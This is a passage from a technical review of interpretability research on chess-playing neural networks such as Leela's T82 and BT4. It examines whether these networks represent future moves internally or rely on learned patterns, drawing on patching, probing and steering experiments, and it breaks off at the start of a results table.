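The more serious limit is that the formula takes the evaluations Q(a) as given. A model-free agent has to estimate them from rewards it has received, whereas AlphaZero obtains them by using the rules to run the game forward. Grill and colleagues acknowledge this difference and describe their method as policy optimisation that uses tree search to estimate the evaluations. So their result shows that AlphaZero and model-free agents turn evaluations into probabilities in similar ways, but AlphaZero still needs a model to get the evaluations.

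The training loop as a whole improves the network's play using only the rules and the results of games, so AlphaZero's network is more than an imitator. But the argument from reward to internal models requires an agent that had no model or planner to learn from, and AlphaZero had both at every move. The "difference of degree" argument is also weaker for T82, which took no part in the loop.

### Targets, data and play

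Besides supplying targets, search can help an agent by choosing its moves, both during training, which changes the positions the network learns from, and when the finished agent plays. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses by testing five versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Sokoban, several video games and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

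| Where the agent used a full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; its targets looked only one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training and remained when the search was removed. Targets and data contributed about equally overall, but targets mattered more in Go and Sokoban, the tasks most like chess. T82 benefited from search in both ways, because searches also chose the moves in its training games. Miłosz and colleagues mention a drawback of training on such games, which is that a network playing without search will reach different positions.

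Another result makes it less likely that a network simply copies its depth of look-ahead from the search that trains it. Hamrick and colleagues limited how far ahead the search could look during training and found that two steps were enough for reasonable performance, even in Go and Sokoban. One plausible explanation is that depth builds up over repeated rounds of training. If the value network's estimates already reflect what happens two steps later, a two-step search that uses them covers about four steps, and the next round can cover more. The network might then look further ahead than any single search that trained it.

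These results apply only partly to chess. The study did not include chess, its searches were short (between 10 and 150 simulations), and MuZero had to learn its model. The version with no full search still used the model to look one step ahead, so it was not entirely model-free. Go also differed from most of the other tasks, and chess probably differs in the same ways. Go was the only task in which careful exploration deep in the tree made a difference, and one of two in which search during the final test helped a great deal.

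### How much strength survives without the search

Chess networks play much worse when the search is removed, so they have not absorbed everything it does. In the table below, the figures for AlphaZero and T82 come from Ruoss and colleagues. Those for Leela-CF and Leela-CNN come from Monroe and colleagues, who put their ratings on the same scale. Leela-CF is a Chessformer with 191 million parameters (adjustable weights), and Leela-CNN is a convolutional network of almost the same size. The percentages are scores on a set of 10,000 puzzles.

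| Network | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (56.1%) | 1,992 (82.0%) | 2,470 (95.6%) |
| Leela T82 | 2,292 (88.6%) | 2,418 (95.9%) | 2,858 (99.6%) |
| Leela-CNN | 2,096 (82.1%) | 2,168 (92.5%) | not tested |
| Leela-CF | 2,374 (93.5%) | 2,466 (97.2%) | not tested |

By their Elo ratings, AlphaZero's policy network would score about 2% of the points against AlphaZero with search, and T82's policy network would score about 4% against Leela with search. Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as a convolutional network, but its dimensions match those of the transformer in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues rated that transformer at 2,268 without search, close to the 2,292 in the table.

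Elo ratings depend on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues note that one searchless network is rated 2,895 against humans online but only 2,299 among chess programs. The differences within the table are therefore more reliable than the absolute ratings.

All four networks gain 72 to 215 points in the value-only setting, which adds one move of look-ahead outside the network. The policy networks may not have fully learned to anticipate even the next position. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead, because the policy and value networks learned from different targets, and the value network may evaluate moves better for other reasons.

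How much a network can learn from a search also depends on its type. Leela-CF is 278 points stronger than Leela-CNN when each uses only its policy network, and it solves 93.5% of the puzzles, compared with 82.1% for Leela-CNN. Both learned from Leela's self-play, although not from the same games. One would expect a large difference if each network has to construct its own way of predicting the search's answers. The difference might be smaller if the search targets supplied a ready-made procedure.

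Leela-CF also became stronger than the network whose searches produced its training data. This is possible because that network is much stronger with search than without it, and Leela-CF was trained on the search results.

Ruoss and colleagues carried out the purest test of distillation. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

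The transformer reached a rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move. The transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorization cannot explain the transformer's puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's search, but that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach".

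The transformer was about as strong as T82's policy network, although the two were trained on results from different kinds of search. This suggests that reaching this level doesn't depend on one particular search procedure. But it doesn't show how either network chooses its moves, because two equally strong networks may work quite differently inside.

Ruoss and colleagues found one sign that such networks calculate in steps. They compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Those with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80%. The researchers had expected extra layers to help if each layer carries out part of a search and passes the result to the next. The improvement is only weak evidence of such a search, because extra layers also help with many tasks that involve no search.

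## Look-ahead found inside Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues provided the first direct evidence that a strong chess network represents later moves and uses them to choose its current move. They do not claim that T82 does this in every position. General knowledge is often enough to find a good move, so they looked for positions where that knowledge would probably fail.

### Choosing the puzzles

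They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website that extracts them automatically from human games. Each puzzle has exactly one winning move and comes with its principal variation. Every variation had at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

Jenner and colleagues then filtered the puzzles with the help of a much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters to T82's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

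- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The condition on the player's moves removes puzzles that a network can solve with simple patterns. T82 has to solve the puzzle because a network that fails might represent any of many wrong lines, and the researchers would not know which one to look for. If the opponent had several good replies, nobody could predict the third move from the starting position. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

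Little Demon 2 also helped choose the altered positions for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. It kept those that cut T82's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly lowered Little Demon 2's. It then selected the one that changed Little Demon 2's output the least. Each alteration therefore ruined the right move for a reason that the weaker network did not detect.

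### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

The paper's main example is a puzzle with White to move. (Players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8.) The black king is in the corner on h8 with a pawn in front of it on h7, and White has a rook on d4. The only winning move is knight to g6, which gives check. Black has to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h column. The rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A player who only counted pieces would reject the knight move because it loses a knight without winning anything in return.

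The altered copy differs from this position at h6. That square lies between h4 and the king, so a piece there blocks the rook's check and the sacrifice fails.

T82 scores a move from the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the *target square*). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares of those moves. To test this, they patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the right move.

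In the early layers, replacing h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, which was also expected because the network reads the knight move's score partly from that square. But in the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The architecture does not require this, because attention heads can move information between any two squares, so information about h6 could have gone directly to g6.

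The same pattern held on average across all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured it in *log odds*, which for a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, replacing the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to only 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the most damaging of those squares in each puzzle.

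The squares of the opponent's reply were not important in the same way. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network does not make the first move look worse.

### How the information reaches the first move

If the activations on h4 contain information about the mate, that information has to reach g6 before the network scores the knight move. An attention head transfers information between squares using a 64 × 64 table of weights, where each entry determines how much one square receives from another. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect than the rest. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in this head's table was the one that brings information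 from the third move's target square to the first move's.

They then set only that entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect than zeroing that one. A single entry can matter this much even though T82 computes about 1.5 million attention entries for each position. In most puzzles, however, the effect was smaller.

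Other heads follow the way the pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 that resemble bishop moves and 29 that resemble rook moves. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after the third move. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that lands there, such as the rook heads for a rook arriving on h4. They left the connection to the rook's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move.

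This test used puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. This supports the idea that the network processes the consequences of a later move as well as storing where the piece will land.

T82's designers gave it, for each square, a list of the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The network still had to learn which moves belong to which piece. But the list matters for the argument that reward alone produces internal models, because it gave T82 part of the geometry of chess before any training on search results.

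### Reading the third move

These interventions show that the network needs the information on h4, but not that the information is about a rook move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the third move's target square. The probe compares the activations h_y of each square y with the activations h_f of the first move's target square. Leaving out a bias term, it computes

Pr(third move lands on y) = softmax_y [ (U h_y) · (V h_f) ],

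where the matrices U and V reduce 768 numbers to 32, and the softmax turns the 64 resulting scores into probabilities. L12H12 computes its attention weights in much the same way, but the researchers trained U and V from scratch.

On held-out puzzles, the probe identified the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Random guessing among 64 squares would succeed 1.6% of the time, so a probe can extract a little from the position itself, but far too little to explain 92%.

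A more direct demonstration would be to change the future move inside the network and show that the first move changes to match, but Jenner told Filan that the group had no such result. Subtracting what the probe had found from the activations often harmed the network's play, but other changes to the activations harmed it about as much. The case for look-ahead therefore depends on combining the probe with the interventions. Someone who rejects look-ahead has to explain why, in the middle of the network, the landing square of a move two turns away matters more than any other square.

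All of this evidence concerns future moves, whereas an environment model predicts future positions. In a post introducing the team's work on the forum LessWrong, Jenner explains that the original idea was to probe for future board positions. This proved difficult, partly because a simple probe's success depends heavily on how the researcher describes the future board. T82 may not represent whole future positions. To find the knight sacrifice, it might need only a few facts about the final position, such as that a rook on h4 attacks the king and nothing can block it.

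### How far the result extends

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. Before they filtered out the puzzles that Little Demon 2 could solve, their results were noisy and the effects often small. The mechanisms seem much less common in ordinary positions, though Jenner calls this an anecdotal impression. Even in the filtered set, some puzzles showed no effect. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that T82 always looks ahead to some extent but can often find the right move by rules of thumb anyway, so removing the look-ahead changes nothing.

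The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there. The evidence is strongest for sacrifices, since the effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17% of selected puzzles. In those puzzles, the result for L12H12 was even reversed, with zeroing the single entry doing less damage than zeroing all the others.

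It also comes only from puzzles that T82 solves, though Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on puzzles that it gets wrong.

Finally, the experiments do not show what procedure the network follows. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's mate, and look for a first move that makes it possible, which need not be a form of search. Or it might consider several first moves and assess each by its best follow-up, which is a form of search.

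### Five and seven moves

Cruz extended the tests on T82 to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. To distinguish types of puzzle, Cruz numbered the target squares in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice is type 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on a new square. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares.

The sorting showed that L12H12 mattered most in puzzles of type 112, particularly those that end in checkmate. In types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Another head, L12H17, carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first in some longer puzzles, and it was more active when there was no checkmate. T82 therefore seems to have several mechanisms for different kinds of tactics.

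The type of puzzle also affected how much the fifth move mattered. The table gives Cruz's results for three ways the last three moves of a line can be related.

| The last three moves of the line | Effect of patching the last move's target square |
|---|---|
| The player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player moves somewhere new | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
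| The player moves, the opponent moves somewhere else, and the player captures on that square | Weak |

The same order held when the last of the three was the third move, and roughly held when it was the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network uses similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, which would be more general than a separate rule for each distance. But there were exceptions, and the order might also reflect the puzzles. Recapturing a piece is often an obvious move, so a network may need to store less about it, however far ahead the move is.

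The look-ahead is weaker for more distant moves. Probes predicted the fifth move less accurately than the third. For the seventh, they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network, and patching the move's square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what T82 can process. The evidence on the seventh move comes from about 2,200 puzzles, which Cruz had to select by looser standards because long puzzles are rare.

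In puzzles where five moves land on five different squares, Cruz's probes also predicted the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) with high accuracy, although patching those squares had little effect. So the network represents the opponent's moves, which makes it more likely to represent a connected sequence than an isolated follow-up. But there is no causal evidence that it uses the opponent's moves to choose its own.

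### Two lines at once

To test whether T82 considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and made confident predictions about how each line would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the main line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 of Lichess's roughly four million puzzles qualified. Cruz then altered each position in a way that spoiled both lines.

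When Cruz patched the first-move square of one line, the network became more likely to choose the other line. Patching the third-move square instead often had the same effect, as one would expect if the network represents both lines and each line's later moves support its first move.

It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so when only two moves are likely, anything that lowers one raises the other. T82 might score each line independently and compare the scores only in the final step, when it turns them into probabilities. Cruz's results for L12H12 fit this, since in these positions the head carried information within each line but not from one line to the other.

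An informal test by Jenner's group avoids this difficulty because it uses the network's estimate of the game's result instead of its choice of move. Jenner told Filan that the group set up a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack. The estimate stayed high when they interfered with one attack, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. The network apparently treated either attack as sufficient to win, which requires combining information about the two. The group found no way to repeat the test on many puzzles and never published it.

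Further evidence comes from BT4, a stronger Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each layer of BT4 with a large set of *features*, simple units of which only 30 are active on any square. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". The researchers removed features one at a time, recorded how the probability of a chosen move changed, and mapped how the most influential features affected one another.

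They compared these maps for the two moves that BT4 considered most likely in each position. If we pool the 100 most influential features for each move, on average only about 7% of the pool influenced both. When BT4 strongly preferred one of the moves, the figure was below 2%. Like Cruz's results, this suggests that BT4 evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel, with little exchange between them, and compares them at the end. In tree search, by contrast, what the search finds in one line determines which line it explores next.

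Lin and colleagues also traced the knight sacrifice in BT4. Some of the features behind the move represented the h7 pawn's defence of g6, which lets Black capture the knight. Others represented a rook attack from h4. Further features, including one in layer 14, passed information about the mate back to g6. The researchers had not trained any of these features to predict future moves, so the result does not depend on a purpose-built probe. It also shows that T82 is not the only network with this kind of look-ahead. But it is a single example interpreted by hand, and the features only approximate BT4's layers.

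### Calculation or multi-move patterns?

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether T82 really plans or just matches sophisticated patterns. The LessWrong user p.b. had already raised this point in comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, using the knight sacrifice as an example.

Suppose a network first learns that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h column. The rule sometimes fails, so training adds exceptions. The move is bad if a black bishop on d2 can block the check on h6, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network with this *multi-move pattern* would not be following the moves one by one, but it would still have to keep track of h4, so replacing the activations there would damage its choice just as it damages T82's.

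According to p.b., the difference would show in unfamiliar positions. If no bishop had ever blocked this mate in the training games, the network with the pattern would play the knight move anyway and lose a knight. A network that calculated would follow the line to the position after the rook move and find that the bishop can block.

Jenner replied that generality is a matter of degree. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for their mirror image, for rook mates on any column, or for any mate that any piece might block. Jenner places T82 somewhere in the middle and points to the attention heads, which seem to function similarly in a wide range of positions. p.b. still considers this pattern recognition, because even if a network has a general mechanism for detecting that a bishop can reach h6, it has to learn that this matters for the knight sacrifice.

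The disagreement has little effect on the claim that T82 looks ahead, because a network can look ahead even if it learned to do so one family of patterns at a time. The disagreement matters much more for the claim about internal models. An environment model works out what each move does to the board, so it should handle combinations of moves that never came up in training, while a collection of multi-move patterns might not.

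One of Lin and colleagues' examples fits p.b.'s description. White could checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn from g2, where it had no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the difference to features related to the safety of White's queen and king. A program that tried each legal move would have found the mate with or without the pawn. Mistakes like this are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but this one shows that its choice of move can depend on associations unrelated to the winning line.

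### A test on composed problems

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. tested the objection using the network's prediction of the game's result. If the network chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, it should also predict a win with high confidence, but if it chooses the move because it looks promising, it may be only moderately confident of winning.

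The test used problems composed as puzzles, which tend to look unlike real games and have first moves that are hard to guess. From 193,704 problems published by the German composition society Schwalbe, p.b. kept 54,424 that followed the normal rules and had a solution Stockfish could confirm. In many of these, White has several ways to win and the challenge is to find the fastest, which Leela's network was not trained to do. Only 1,895 had exactly one winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

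The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895. But other results did not look like calculation:

- It solved long mates more often than short ones.
- Its predicted chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% for those it missed.
- When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance fell to almost zero even in problems that the network solved.

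A person who finds a forced mate becomes certain of winning, regardless of how many pieces are missing. The network showed no such jump in certainty. p.b. concluded from this that calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's success, but accepted that it might look ahead occasionally.

The result for longer mates is hard to interpret because, as p.b. points out, short problems may need more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves to make interesting. Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend when they tested BT4 on Lichess puzzles, where its accuracy fell steadily from 99.6% for mates in one to 89.0% for mates in three and 70.7% for mates in five. That looks more like calculation, but pattern recognition could produce the same decline, since longer patterns are more varied and each one is rarer in the training games. So neither trend helps much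 to distinguish calculation from pattern recognition.

Jenner's reply dealt mainly with the missing jump in confidence, which is more informative. Jenner argued that these problems are so hard that the network often does not find the winning line, and that it gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move happens to look natural. If so, its prediction should stay moderate, and the test is weak evidence about puzzles that the network understands. Jenner's group had tried to exclude lucky guesses by discarding every puzzle in which Little Demon 2 found the player's moves.

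The paper's appendix gives some support for this reply. Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and measured the predicted chance of a win instead of the probability of the right move. The pattern was similar, and the third move's target square was again unusually important. So on their puzzles, the network's assessment of the position does depend on the later move. The two sets of results are compatible if T82 looks ahead in tactical positions that resemble its training games, but does so much less reliably in artificial ones. That would limit how general its look-ahead can be.

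By the end of the exchange, the two sides were fairly close. Jenner thinks it plausible that look-ahead provides only a small part of Leela's strength and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner rejects the claim that the test rules out a larger role, because the test also used a narrow selection of puzzles.

They still disagree about what learning to search would involve. According to p.b., training should have a turning point, after which a network discards much of its stored knowledge because a general algorithm has made it unnecessary. This happens in some networks that learn simple artificial tasks, but p.b. believes it has not happened in Leela. Jenner would also say that Leela has not reached such a point, but doubts that there is one. Jenner thinks networks could lie anywhere between a table of memorised answers and an exhaustive search,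 and that Leela is far from both.

p.b. proposed an experiment that could make the disagreement more concrete. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to recognise forced mates, but would leave one type of mating attack out of the forced-mate examples while keeping it in the move-choice examples. If the network could follow its own moves to the end, it should still recognise the missing type. Jenner answered that the result would depend on how broad the missing type was and how many layers the two tasks shared. A network with mostly shared layers might recognise the missing type without following the line.

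### The training target

Jenner and colleagues compared T82 with a copy with random weights. This shows that training gave the network its representations of later moves, but not which aspect of the training was responsible. Cruz also studied T82, and Lin and colleagues studied a larger network from the same project, which also learned from the results of tree search. Between them, they varied the puzzles, the parts of the network they interfered with and the distance of the future move, but none of them varied the training target.

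To separate the effect of search targets from that of selection for good play, researchers would need to train networks with the same architecture on different targets and run the same tests on each. One network might learn from visit counts and another only from the results of its own games.

A system trained on a different target provides limited evidence but cannot replace this comparison. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the next move in the solutions to Lichess puzzles. On new puzzles that involved sacrifices, it found the right move 46% of the time, compared with 16% for copying the move from the most similar training position. So a network can learn to choose moves that help only later in the game, even without training on visit counts. But this result doesn't show whether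 the network represents later moves internally. The image generator also learned from answers that a search had helped to produce, because Lichess relies on computer analysis to find the solutions.

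## Where the network departs from its search target

Leela's policy network does not always choose the move that its search target would favour. In some puzzles, it ranks the right move first partway through its computation, but later layers replace it with another move. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of these cases in T82 and worked out what the search target would have been in each. Miłosz and colleagues took a stronger Leela network and trained it further on games it played against itself without search.

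### The preferred move at each layer

T82 normally produces move probabilities only after the last of its 15 layers. Sandmann and colleagues read its preferences at earlier layers with the *logit lens*, a technique from research on language models. They switch off everything the later layers would add, keep the rescaling steps those layers apply, and pass the result to the network's ordinary output stage. The logit lens has no trained parts of its own, unlike some other methods, which train a decoder to predict the final output from a middle layer. Such a decoder would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layer and the final output.

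The readouts can play chess, so the researchers entered them in a tournament. With layers numbered from 0, the ratings were as follows.

| Readout after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 (next to last) | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

The last layer alone adds about 600 points, so it clearly does more good than harm in ordinary play.

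A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the right first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on b1 with the queen. White recaptures, and a black rook mates on a1. The queen capture was the top choice from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability reached 57%. In the final output its probability was 36.0%, just behind a quiet pawn move at 36.1%. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

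For their detailed tests, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, 23,601 that T82 solves. They used the same weak network as Jenner and colleagues to filter out easy puzzles. They also required T82 to assign a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves after the first move was played. This makes it more likely that T82 can follow the winning line, but it also biases the sample towards finding look-ahead.

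### Look-ahead in puzzles the network gets wrong

The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect on the probability of the right first move. In 61.6% of the puzzles, the one entry in head L12H12 that brings information from that square to the first move's square mattered more than the other 4,095 entries combined. Of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two showed the same pattern and two had no visible effect.

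On the forgotten puzzles, probes for the third move reached up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten ones.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally here and that T82 computes the right solution but does not use it. A preference for aggressive moves could also explain the result in at least some of the puzzles. T82's middle layers tend to favor such moves, and 98.3% of the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so these layers would rank some solutions first without calculating anything. In one puzzle that T82 eventually solves, layers 9 and 10 prefer a queen check that loses the queen.

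One experiment helps to separate the two explanations. It took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13, then cut the single L12H12 entry and checked layer 13 again.

- Cutting that entry removed the right move from the top in 29.9% of the puzzles.
- Cutting all the other entries in the head did so in 9.8%.
- Cutting the entry together with its counterpart in a second head, L13H3, did so in 44.4%.

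The intermediate answer depends on look-ahead in a substantial share of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the information can also travel by other routes. But the network still ranked the correct move first at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In many of the rest, a middle layer may have favored an aggressive move that happened to be correct.

The value network's predictions are another reason to be careful with the phrase "computes the right solution". Its average predicted chance of winning is 63.0% in solved puzzles but 21.6% in forgotten ones, where it rises to 75.6% after the solution's first move. In the queen example it rises from 8% to 99%. If T82 had fully worked out the win beforehand, one might expect its prediction to be high before that move. This resembles the missing jump in confidence that p.b. found in composed problems.

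Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low prediction to the policy network's move choices. If we average the value network's predictions for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the policy network's probabilities, we get a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. The value network behaves as if the player would choose moves the way the policy network does, and the policy network gives the solution a probability of only 16.9% on average. This suggests that the value network underestimates its training target in these positions, because it learned from games in which a search chose the moves, and a search would usually have found the win.

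### What the search would have taught

T82 might get these puzzles wrong because it learned the search's mistakes. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every puzzle, using the settings from the run that generated T82's training data. The resulting visit counts show what the search target would have been for each puzzle.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
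| Mean probability of the solution in the search target | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Puzzles in which the target favours the solution | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability of the solution at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution in the final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy with the target at layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy with the target in the final output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

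The search is almost as decisive in the forgotten puzzles as in the solved ones, so errors in the search can't explain T82's mistakes. The last layer moves the output much closer to the target in solved puzzles but usually further away in forgotten ones.

T82 itself guided these searches, but its training targets came from an earlier model's searches. The table therefore shows a reconstruction of the target, and the earlier model's search might have missed a few more solutions. The result is so one-sided that this is very unlikely to change the conclusion.

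With Leela's normal playing settings, a search of only 8 positions chooses the solution in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and a search of 800 positions does so in 97.8%. Once the search has tried the right move, the value network often correctly rates the new position as good.

### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were too cautious. To measure this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which score things like the safety of the king and threats against pieces. For each term c and each layer, they calculated

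Σ_m π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, and π(m) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to the move. The result is the average change in the term if a player picked moves according to that layer. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on attacking.

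The researchers then added a fixed vector to the activations of every square after layer 13, in the direction that makes the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They had calculated this direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this *steering* raised the share that T82 solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

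This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering uncovers answers the network had already calculated. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had got right. Puzzles nearly always have a forceful solution, so a general push towards aggression should help even where there is no hidden answer to recover. (It gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Together, these figures imply that about 450 of T82's roughly 1,140 failures in the general set were forgotten puzzles, so most failures were of another kind.)

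Stockfish's terms are also only stand-ins for whatever T82 represents internally. A simple preference for certain types of move, such as checks, could instead explain the effect. Sandmann and colleagues tested this and found that such preferences explain part of it, although three of their four safety terms worked better than would be expected from these preferences alone.

### Does this count against copying?

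On forgotten puzzles, T82 departs from its search target in a consistent direction while using internal computations that indicate the target's answer. This is a problem for a crude version of the copying view, in which the network reproduces the search's answers because it was trained to.

In these puzzles, the search target is the winning move. A network that copied the search perfectly would play it, and so would one that had simply learned to win. T82 doesn't, so it fails both to copy the search and to find the win. These failures therefore don't support the rival reading, that T82 looks ahead because this helps it play well.

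To tell the readings apart, we would need to see whether the network repeats the search's mistakes, but the rerun contains almost none. Among the forgotten puzzles, the target missed the solution in only 49, and T82 gets all of those wrong by definition. Among the solved puzzles, the target almost never missed it.

Sandmann and colleagues also point out that positions like these most likely never occurred in T82's training. If they had, the search target would have favoured the solution. The puzzles therefore show how the network generalises to unfamiliar positions, and a network that closely matches its target in training can easily generalise badly.

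T82 presumably learned both its caution and its look-ahead from the search targets. In ordinary positions, the search often recommends quiet moves, so a network that prefers them will match the search more often. In forgotten puzzles, this preference overrides the look-ahead. None of this shows whether look-ahead would have developed without the search.

### Training on game results without a search

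Miłosz and colleagues come closer to answering that question because they trained a network on its own games without tree search. They started from BT4, the 191-million-parameter network in which Lin and colleagues had traced a knight sacrifice. BT4 had already learned from search targets, so the experiment tests what reward adds to a search-trained network.

The program plays 1,024 games in parallel. At each training step, it makes one move in every game, choosing at random according to the policy network's probabilities. It then uses the value network to judge whether the move turned out better or worse than expected:

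A = [1 − v(s′)] − v(s).

The value v is the predicted score of the player to move, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The position before the move is s, and the position after it, with the opponent to move, is s′. If v(s) is 0.5 and v(s′) is 0.1, then A = (1 − 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.4, and training makes the move more likely. If A is negative, training makes the move less likely. When a game ends, the actual result replaces v(s′). The prediction for s′ comes from a slowly changing average of recent versions of the network, which keeps the prediction stable.

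Training of this kind can quickly make a network play the same few moves all the time. The researchers compared four ways of dealing with this, where π₀(a) is the original network's probability for a move and π(a) is the new one:

- No regulariser, so that only the judgement A affects the policy.
- The usual entropy bonus.
- A *reverse-KL* penalty, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), which is large when the new network favours moves that the original thought unlikely.
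- A *forward-KL* penalty, Σ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a)/π(a)), which is large when the new network abandons moves that the original thought likely.

Each version was run with a fixed temperature and with an adaptive one that makes move choice less random once the game is decided according to the value network. The penalties are always defined relative to a search-trained network, so the versions without a regulariser are the closest to training on reward alone.

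In the table, hard puzzles are those with a Lichess rating of at least 2,400. The Elo changes have a margin of error of about 8 points.

| Regulariser | Temperature | All puzzles | Hard puzzles | Mates in four | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original BT4) | – | 93.9% | 60.0% | 77.2% | – |
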